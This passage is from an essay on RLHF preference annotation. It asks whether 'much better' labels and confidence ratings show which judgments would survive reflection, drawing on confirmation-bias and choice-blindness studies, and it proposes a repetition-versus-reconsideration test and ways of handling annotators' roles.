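| 2 | 8% | 11% |
| 3 | 2% | 87% |

With small random errors, the strongest impressions are the least likely to be wrong. With occasional false beliefs, an impression of 3 is usually wrong, because accurate impressions are rarely that strong and a false belief is the likelier explanation. An impression of 5 would usually be right, because a false belief would then have exaggerated a real preference instead of reversing it. The numbers are illustrative, but both columns include only error, so even someone who accepts the refinement view can't assume that strong preferences survive more often. The transformation view adds changes in a person's standards, which the model leaves out.

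### How confidence makes judgments persist

Strong judgments may last because they are well founded, in which case confidence should accompany persistence without causing it. But confidence itself may make people keep their judgments, even when they are wrong. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these possibilities in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* by raising people's confidence without making them more accurate.

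Participants watched a cloud of moving dots, judged whether it was moving left or right, and rated their confidence. They then saw a second sample of dots and made a final choice. The second sample always moved in the same direction as the first, so participants could use it to correct a mistake. In some trials, the researchers changed the display in a way that made people slightly more confident (by about 0.2 standard deviations) but had no detectable effect on their accuracy or speed.

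Among the 28 participants in the first study, those whose confidence rose more because of the change in the display also had a larger drop in how often they changed their minds (a correlation of −0.69). Two further studies found this correlation again. Because it is a correlation across people, some other difference in how they responded to the display could explain both effects. But the correlation remained after adjusting for changes in accuracy and speed. The researchers also looked at how people used the second sample.

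They considered two explanations, both based on the drift-diffusion model. A confident person might begin the second decision with a head start towards her original choice. That could be reasonable, because high confidence may mean that she gathered more evidence the first time. Or she might give less weight to evidence against her choice, which would be confirmation bias. These would affect a change of mind differently. Suppose the boundaries are at +1 and −1, and the new evidence favours changing:

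| Effect of confidence | Chance of changing, moderate evidence (drift of 1) | Chance of changing, strong evidence (drift of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 99.8% |
| Starts halfway to her original choice | 64% | 95% |
| Gives contrary evidence a fifth of its weight | 60% | 77% |

With moderate evidence, the head start and the bias look almost the same. Strong evidence mostly overcomes the head start but not the bias. If annotators only had a head start, a developer could show them good enough counterarguments and find out which of their judgments would survive reflection, but bias would make this much harder.

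Rollwage and colleagues found both effects in a second study with 23 people, and the bias was larger. In a third study, they recorded the brain activity of 25 people and trained a program to recognize from it whether someone was leaning towards left or right. After confident choices, the activity followed the new dots closely if they supported the choice and hardly at all if they contradicted it. The same bias helped people who had been right at first, since they gave confirming evidence extra weight. Confident people will therefore tend to keep both their correct judgments and their mistakes, so a judgment's persistence is weak evidence of whether it was correct.

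Confident people also choose to look at different evidence. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues (2022) briefly showed people two patches of dots and asked which contained more. After choosing and rating their confidence, participants had four seconds to look at the patches again, one at a time, switching between them as often as they liked. Then they chose again.

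Comparing the patches properly requires looking at both, but people looked longer at the one they had chosen, and more so the more confident they were. The longer they looked at their chosen patch, the less likely they were to change their minds. Some of the extra looking may have been sensible, because people also looked longer at the correct patch. The screen also highlighted the chosen patch throughout, which may have drawn their eyes to it. People's second choices were still more accurate than their first, so looking again helped despite the bias.

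In a second experiment, Kaanders and colleagues added a condition in which the experimenters controlled how long each patch stayed on the screen. Both patches appeared for the same time in a third of these trials, and one appeared for three times as long as the other in the rest. Here, the time people spent on their chosen patch no longer predicted whether they would keep their choice, so being free to choose where to look seems to matter. Annotators have that freedom, and De Langis and colleagues found that they most often re-read the response they went on to choose.

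The bias can persist even when experimenters control what people see. In the experiments by Rollwage and colleagues, everyone saw the second sample, and confident people still made little use of it when it contradicted them. Both sets of experiments asked people to judge dots, where they have little at stake. People may defend their values more fiercely than a guess about dots, or they may think harder about their values.

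### Resisting an argument

The psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty found in several experiments that people who resisted an argument against their attitude could become more certain of it. Their certainty rose only if they noticed that they had resisted and believed the argument was strong, and it stayed the same if they thought the argument was weak. Those who became more certain were also better at resisting later arguments, and their attitudes were more closely related to their intentions.

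A judgment that has withstood a serious objection deserves more trust than one that has withstood a weak one. But the gain in confidence depends on how strong people believe the objection was, and they can be wrong about that. An annotator who misreads a poor argument and dismisses it, thinking it was the best case against her, could come away surer than before. If a developer then asks how confident she is, her rating will be higher even though she hasn't reflected on a serious objection.

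Certainty doesn't always help an attitude to last. In *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008), Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker proposed that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already tends to have, rather than hardening every attitude. In three experiments, they made people more or less certain of attitudes that were either one-sided or ambivalent. Greater certainty made one-sided attitudes more resistant to persuasion and ambivalent ones less resistant.

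The abortion survey by Luttrell and colleagues couldn't establish that more certainty led to more change among people with mixed views. Clarkson and colleagues manipulated certainty directly, so their results are better evidence that it has this effect. A judgment with a given confidence rating could therefore either resist the next argument or give way to it, depending on whether the annotator sees merit on both sides. Neither outcome shows whether she weighed the argument well.

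### Explaining a choice you didn't make

Written reasons may not be better evidence of reflection than a rating. An annotator must at least think about her choice to explain it, but people can also explain choices they did not make. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used a technique called choice blindness to test how closely such explanations depend on the original choice. In the best-known version, researchers asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, secretly switched the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for preferring a face they had rejected.

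Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of short AI responses. On half of the trials, they then had to justify their choice with only one response on the screen. On four of those trials, the response shown was the one they had rejected, labeled in a heading as their choice. Participants failed to point out the swap in 91% of the 200 cases.

One pair of responses answered a question about why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose the response that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed the response the participant had just rejected, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this false claim as specific and accurate.

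People can give reasons for the opposite of their original judgment, so giving reasons doesn't necessarily test that judgment. A developer who collects a written justification with each label can't treat it as proof that the annotator examined her choice.

The 91% probably overstates how often people were truly unaware. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the response was not the one she had selected. But 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness, and some of the justifications matched the response that the person had originally chosen. Someone might suspect a fault in the website and not mention it. The 18 detected swaps also came from only 11 people, and the other 39 reported none of their four. Many of the preferences may also have been slight. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and a person who barely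 prefers one response can easily find something good to write about the other.

Wu's experiment doesn't establish whether people notice swaps more often when they feel strongly. The paper reports that stronger preferences gave AI judges more protection against false claims about an earlier choice, but "strong" there meant that the preference agreed with the human label in the dataset, which doesn't measure intensity even for an AI judge. The closest evidence about people comes from earlier studies of moral attitudes, in which participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes to their answers, a higher share than for faces or AI responses.

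Wu also cites experiments in which the effects of a swap lasted. People who had defended a face they never chose carried the new preference into later choices, and people whose answers to political questions had been reversed shifted how they intended to vote. A person could therefore give the same answer each time a researcher asks, and support it with reasons, even though the judgment originated in an experimenter's swap.

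### Could confidence record earlier reflection?

Defenders of the refinement view have a good reply to much of this. Confident people may think less about new evidence because they have already done the thinking. A doctor who has compared two treatments for years doesn't need to start again whenever someone raises a familiar objection. If she keeps her judgment at once in an experiment, it has still survived reflection that took place beforehand. Rawls preferred ordinary cases in 1951 for a similar reason, since people have had time to reflect on them. The head start that Rollwage and colleagues found would also be expected if confident people had gathered more evidence before the experiment.

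If this is right, confidence could predict whether a judgment would survive reflection. Suppose 90% of judgments that people have already examined would survive further reflection, compared with 60% of the others. If people have examined 40% of their confident judgments but only 10% of their hesitant ones, 72% of the confident judgments would survive and 63% of the hesitant ones. The confidence rating would predict survival only because it indicates whether the person had already examined the judgment, so a developer who knew that would learn nothing more about survival from the rating.

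The reply that confidence may reflect earlier thought is weaker for judgments about moving dots, which nobody could have thought about beforehand. Rollwage and colleagues made people more confident without improving their judgment, so the extra confidence can't have come from careful thought. In everyday life, we can't tell from a single rating whether confidence came from earlier reflection or from other sources, such as familiarity or fluent prose.

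Annotators are between the doctor and the person watching dots. They have usually never seen the two responses before, but they may have thought a good deal about the kind of choice involved. When a hospice nurse is sure that a gentle reply suits a grieving user, her confidence may rest on hundreds of conversations. Another annotator may be just as sure because the reply resembles sympathy cards she has read. Both would mark "much better", and both might keep their choice after reading a counterargument, but the nurse is more likely to have already considered that argument.

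Even a judgment reached through careful reflection can go out of date. Someone who read up on South African politics in 2017 would have learned, correctly, that Jacob Zuma was president. If she still felt sure of it years later, her confidence would be based on real research, but she would be wrong, because Cyril Ramaphosa replaced Zuma in February 2018.

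## How could a preference dataset tell intensity from reflective stability?

A developer who receives a "slightly better" label or a low confidence rating can discard the comparison, give it less weight in training, or ask the annotator to reconsider it. Discarding is common. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped its "slightly better" labels before testing models, and Meta trained Llama 3's reward model without comparisons with the two weakest preference grades. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when an AI model should apply remembered user preferences, excluded five of 400 situations from one analysis because an annotator had marked them uncertain.

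Each option rests on a different assumption about hesitation. Discarding a hesitant label makes sense if it contains almost no information, as when an annotator clicks at random. Giving it less weight makes sense if it is usually right but less reliable. Asking the annotator to reconsider makes sense if her answer would improve after she examined the relevant reasons and facts. A developer can't tell from the label alone why she hesitated, so applying one rule to every weak label will treat some of them wrongly.

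### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers by what produced them. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no preference. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. A measurement artifact comes from misreading the response or misunderstanding the task. A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, though it may not yet be settled.

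To find examples, they searched PRISM for people who had scored exactly the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases and classified them by hand.

| Type | Cases | Example | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
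| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply that agreed with a political claim scored 63 and 85 | Use in training; may settle with deliberation |

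These counts don't show how common each type is among annotations in general, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. They also sorted cases partly by content. They assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classified every inconsistency about greetings as a non-attitude. But PRISM's annotators scored responses during whole conversations, and the same greeting may have suited one conversation better than another.

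The examples are still a reason not to filter labels by strength. The person who scored a greeting 10 and then 100 gave an emphatic rating both times, while the one unsettled preference that the researchers considered genuine, a political judgment, had moderate scores. If emphatic ratings resemble "much better" labels, a developer who kept only strong labels could discard the political judgment while keeping the greeting ratings.

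Ghafouri and colleagues tested sensitivity to wording with a second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). For that dataset, 100 people each rated 150 requests to an AI system for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. The requests ranged from harmless to clearly dangerous, but most were borderline because Li and colleagues wanted to study disagreement instead of averaging it away.

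Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs of requests to differ only in wording. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. Annotators rated the first reactor request 14.9 points higher on average, so some may have seen a real difference between the two.

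### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed?

The paper's main claim about filtering is that removing the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's harmfulness verdict on 18.6% of requests and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points, but the detailed results support smaller effects.

The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of annotators, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by about 6.6 points. For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators from the full group or from one of the halves. Compared with the full group, the more consistent half gave a different majority verdict on 17 requests and the less consistent half on 11. These add up to 28 of 150, or 18.7%, which is probably where the published figure comes from.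 Keeping only the more consistent annotators would then change the verdict on about 11% of requests. Some of those changes would also occur with a randomly chosen half, because so many requests are borderline.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable because it compares a person's ratings of different requests, not repeated ratings of the same request. It divides the variance of her ratings on one theme, such as privacy, by the variance of randomly chosen sets of her ratings. Suppose she rates five privacy requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from harmless to dangerous. If her ratings on other themes are spread as widely, her ratio is 1, which the researchers interpret as no better than random. Someone who rates all five at 80 gets a ratio of zero. The filter could therefore remove people who make careful distinctions and keep people who react only to the topic. The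 researchers leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

### What discarding hesitant labels loses

Hesitation can come from a difficult trade-off as well as from a small difference in value. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports an experiment in which the researchers set the value of each option, so they knew the exact difference in every comparison. People chose less consistently when the trade-offs were more complex, even when the difference in value was the same. An annotator may likewise hesitate when one answer is safer and the other more useful, because she has to decide how much safety and usefulness matter.

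Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, describe this problem for AI models that grade responses against a list of criteria. In one example, a user asks how to get to campus. One answer gives two options and mentions the cost, while the other gives a single short recommendation. Each wins on two criteria. If the criteria that favour the longer answer have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15, the longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result. Pan and colleagues recommend withholding a verdict unless the grader states the extra assumption that decides the case, and prioritising undecided cases for human review.

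Discarding such cases can change which values the reward model learns. In an invented example, 100 annotators compare a gentle and a blunt reply to a grieving user. Seventy prefer the gentle reply, but 60 of them see a case for bluntness and mark "slightly better". Thirty prefer the blunt reply, and 20 of them mark "much better".

- If the developer discards the slight preferences, the blunt reply wins by 20 to 10.
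- If strong labels count three times as much as slight ones, the gentle reply wins by 90 to 70.
- If strong labels count more than five times as much, the blunt reply wins again.

A moderate weight keeps the majority's view here, while discarding removes most of it because those annotators saw merit on both sides.

To learn whether a judgment survives reflection, a developer has to go back to the person who made it. Sending hesitant comparisons to different annotators shows only what those annotators would choose. Pan and colleagues looked at cases in MultiPref where one response was rated at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Annotators' overall choices went against that response only 0.6% of the time when the ratings were their own, but 28.8% of the time when the ratings were averages from other annotators.

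### Repetition against reconsideration

A reconsidered answer is hard to interpret alone, because people also change their answers when nobody gives them a reason to. A test of reflective survival therefore needs a comparison group that simply answers again. It could work as follows:

1. The annotator chooses between two responses. The software records her margin label, confidence rating and response latency before she sees any further information.
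2. At each level of strength, the software randomly assigns half of her comparisons to repetition and half to reconsideration.
3. A week later, she sees every pair again with her earlier choices hidden. For pairs in the repetition group, she just chooses. For the others, she first reads checked facts and the best reasons for each response, and answers a question about them to show that she has understood.
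4. At each level of strength, the developer subtracts the share of choices that changed under repetition from the share that changed under reconsideration.

Random assignment should make the pairs in the two groups equally difficult on average. Each annotator also contributes to both groups, so an unusually stubborn or changeable person affects both. The table gives two invented cases.

| Invented case | Label | Changed after repetition | Changed after reconsideration | Difference |
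|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | Strong | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| Noise only | Weak | 40% | 42% | 2 points |
| Strong judgments overturned | Strong | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Strong judgments overturned | Weak | 40% | 42% | 2 points |

In the noise-only case, strong labels are much more stable than weak ones, but reconsideration adds two points to both, so strength predicts only how noisy an answer is. In the other case, strong labels are just as stable under repetition, but reasons and facts overturn many of them. An annotator pool with many confident factual mistakes, like the one about Zuma, could produce this pattern. A developer who only repeated the questions would get identical results in both cases.

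If strength predicted whether a preference survives reflection, reconsideration would add more changes to weak labels than to strong ones. For example, the share of labels that changed might rise from 40% to 60% for weak labels and from 20% to 22% for strong ones.

Subtraction is only an approximation, because noise can hide a reasoned change. Suppose reflection reverses a share r of people's preferences, and noise changes answers at the same rate n as before. The rate of change after reconsideration is then

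n + r(1 − 2n)

A difference of two percentage points implies that reflection reversed about 3% of preferences when n is 20%, but 10% when n is 40%. Under this model, the noise-only case would give slight evidence that weak judgments are easier to overturn. Developers should therefore report the estimate of r, the share of preferences that reflection reversed, alongside the plain difference.

Reconsideration may also make people more careful. If it prevents 10 careless changes in every 100 comparisons and causes 12 reasoned ones, the total number of changes rises by only two. Asking a third time, without new material, would help to separate careless changes from reasoned ones, as in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study.

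The developer can repeat the analysis with confidence ratings and latencies in place of labels, comparing each annotator's latencies only with her own on texts of similar length. Testing whether any of these signals measures preference intensity also requires a separate measure of intensity, such as the hypothetical payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected. Annotators should assign a small payment to the pair with the spelling error and hardly ever change their choice. For two medicine doses, they might assign a large payment but often change their choice once they learn which dose is safe. If "much better" labels correlate with the payments but not with the changes caused by reconsideration, they measure intensity and not reflective stability.

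### How many judgments would it take?

The three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, with 46 strong labels and 29 weak ones, was too small to rule out chance. A standard formula gives the number of independent judgments that each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the agreement rates for strong and weak labels. The constants set a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With the study's rates of 73.9% and 58.6%, the formula gives about 146 judgments per group, three to five times as many as the study had.

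Judgments from the same person aren't independent. If each annotator supplies 20 judgments to a group, and any two of them have a correlation of 0.1, the developer needs 2.9 times as many judgments as independent ones would require, or about 420 per group. Assigning every annotator to both the repetition and reconsideration conditions reduces this problem when comparing the two, but doesn't remove it.

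The full test needs more data because it compares two differences. The developer needs about 400 independent judgments in each of the four groups to detect that reconsideration adds 15 points to strong labels and only two to weak ones. Showing that two equal differences match to within five points would take about 2,800 per group. A small study that finds no difference between strong and weak labels is therefore little evidence that there is none.

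### Existing protocols

Some recent projects already collect slow, careful judgments. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI models that judge other models' responses, 15 annotators compared pairs of responses on whether each completed the request and how human-like it sounded. They read both responses, checked facts where necessary, chose one for each criterion with a written reason, and proofread their work. The lead annotator or a colleague then reviewed it. Each example took 12 minutes on average, at $25 an hour.

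This procedure probably catches many factual mistakes, but it collects a preference only after the checking, so it doesn't record which first impressions the checking overturned. Adding a quick choice at the start would record this. At the same pace and pay, each reconsideration would cost about $5, and the 800 in the full test would take 160 hours and cost about $4,000. The repetition half is cheaper. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They recommend separating the original and the repeat by at least 20 other items, or by one to two weeks in more thorough studies.

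In *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group discussions about chess puzzles, trainee annotators labelled the role and usefulness of remarks, saw a set of reference labels, and then revised their own. Their average agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3%. The paper warns that the final figure measures how people responded to the reference, not how reliably they would label independently. If annotators in a preference study are shown the developer's favoured answer when they reconsider, a high rate of change may likewise show only that they follow hints.

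People may also revise more than an argument requires. In one experiment from *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025), 60 participants read an explanation of why a set of beliefs conflicted and said which they would keep, alter or discard. In the simplest problems, one change was enough to restore consistency, but people made 2.14 changes on average. An annotator who learns of a factual error might also change her mind about the response's tone, so a developer should ask which of her judgments changed as well as whether her choice did.

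The closest precedent for comparing different kinds of review is *(De)Noise* (2024). People made 30 decisions about apartments and then reviewed them, using either a basic procedure or one of several interventions. *(De)Noise* measured how many decisions people updated and whether their estimates became more accurate and consistent. Preferences have no accuracy to measure, so the proposed test depends on comparing review with repetition.

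In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), the economists Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people which abstract rules of rational choice they wanted to follow, had them choose between lotteries, and let them revise their rules or choices when the two conflicted. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) reports that 47% of people with a conflict revised their choice to fit the rule, while 13% gave up the rule. In a shorter online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that such mistakes were correlated with response times, so latency may give some indication of which choices people would correct. But some of the 47% may have changed their choice just because they were asked again.

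Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, likewise show people their inconsistent choices and let them reconsider, to measure preferences with fewer mistakes. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that experiments of this kind involve some "education" or "preaching". The same problem would arise if annotators reconsidered their preferences between AI responses, because whoever selects the reasons they see can influence the result. Using reasons written by annotators who favoured each response would limit the developer's influence.

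### Does the annotator's role matter?

Even a complete test would leave open how much a strong preference should count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that such design decisions depend on the annotators' role. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgments to new cases. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes and prefers. Or they may represent the public, with the authority to make decisions that give developers a reason to act. Coyne doesn't discuss preference intensity, but each role has implications for how much it should count.

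| Annotator's role | How much should strength count? | What should happen to a hesitant label? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Only as a guide to what the designers would think | Refer it to the designers |
| Evidence about facts | As far as confidence predicts accuracy | Supply facts and ask again |
| Evidence about a community's views | Fully, if the aim is to learn how strongly people feel | Keep it, because mild views are part of the result |
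| Authority | Probably not at all, unless the voting rule says so | Count it like any other vote |

Coyne's example of evidence about facts is a judgment of whether a medication dose is correct. Suppose one annotator is 95% sure that an answer is right and two others are each 75% sure that it is wrong. If their errors are independent and their confidence is accurate, the answer is still right with a probability of about 68%. It makes sense for the confident annotator to outweigh the two hesitant ones here only because confidence predicts who is correct. Strength of feeling alone would not justify the extra weight.

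The case for giving strong labels extra weight is weaker when annotators have authority. Coyne notes that majority rule is the default way to settle disagreements, though some philosophers doubt it. In the example of the grieving user, majority rule would choose the gentle reply by 70 to 30, and discarding the hesitant votes would reverse the decision. Extra weight would also give more influence to anyone who marked "much better" every time. Supporters of intensity weighting could reply that a minority with a great deal at stake may have a fair claim to more influence.

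Reconsideration also means something different in each role. Designers can explain what they want to annotators who are extending the designers' judgment, but the same explanation could compromise the independence of annotators who are representatives. Coyne argues that training annotators on worked examples and overruling them when they deviate are incompatible with giving them authority.

Coyne recommends separate procedures for different qualities because one role rarely suits them all. He would generally leave style to the designers and ask a representative group whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy. On that view, a developer could give extra weight to confident judgments about medical facts but not to those about political questions.

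Many instructions don't specify the annotator's role. Coyne cites OpenAI's request that annotators ensure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether they should apply company policy, community standards or their own views. An annotator who marks "slightly better" under such instructions may have a strong preference of her own and be unsure only about what the company wants. A clearer question would resolve that uncertainty, even without more facts about the responses, which wouldn't help her.
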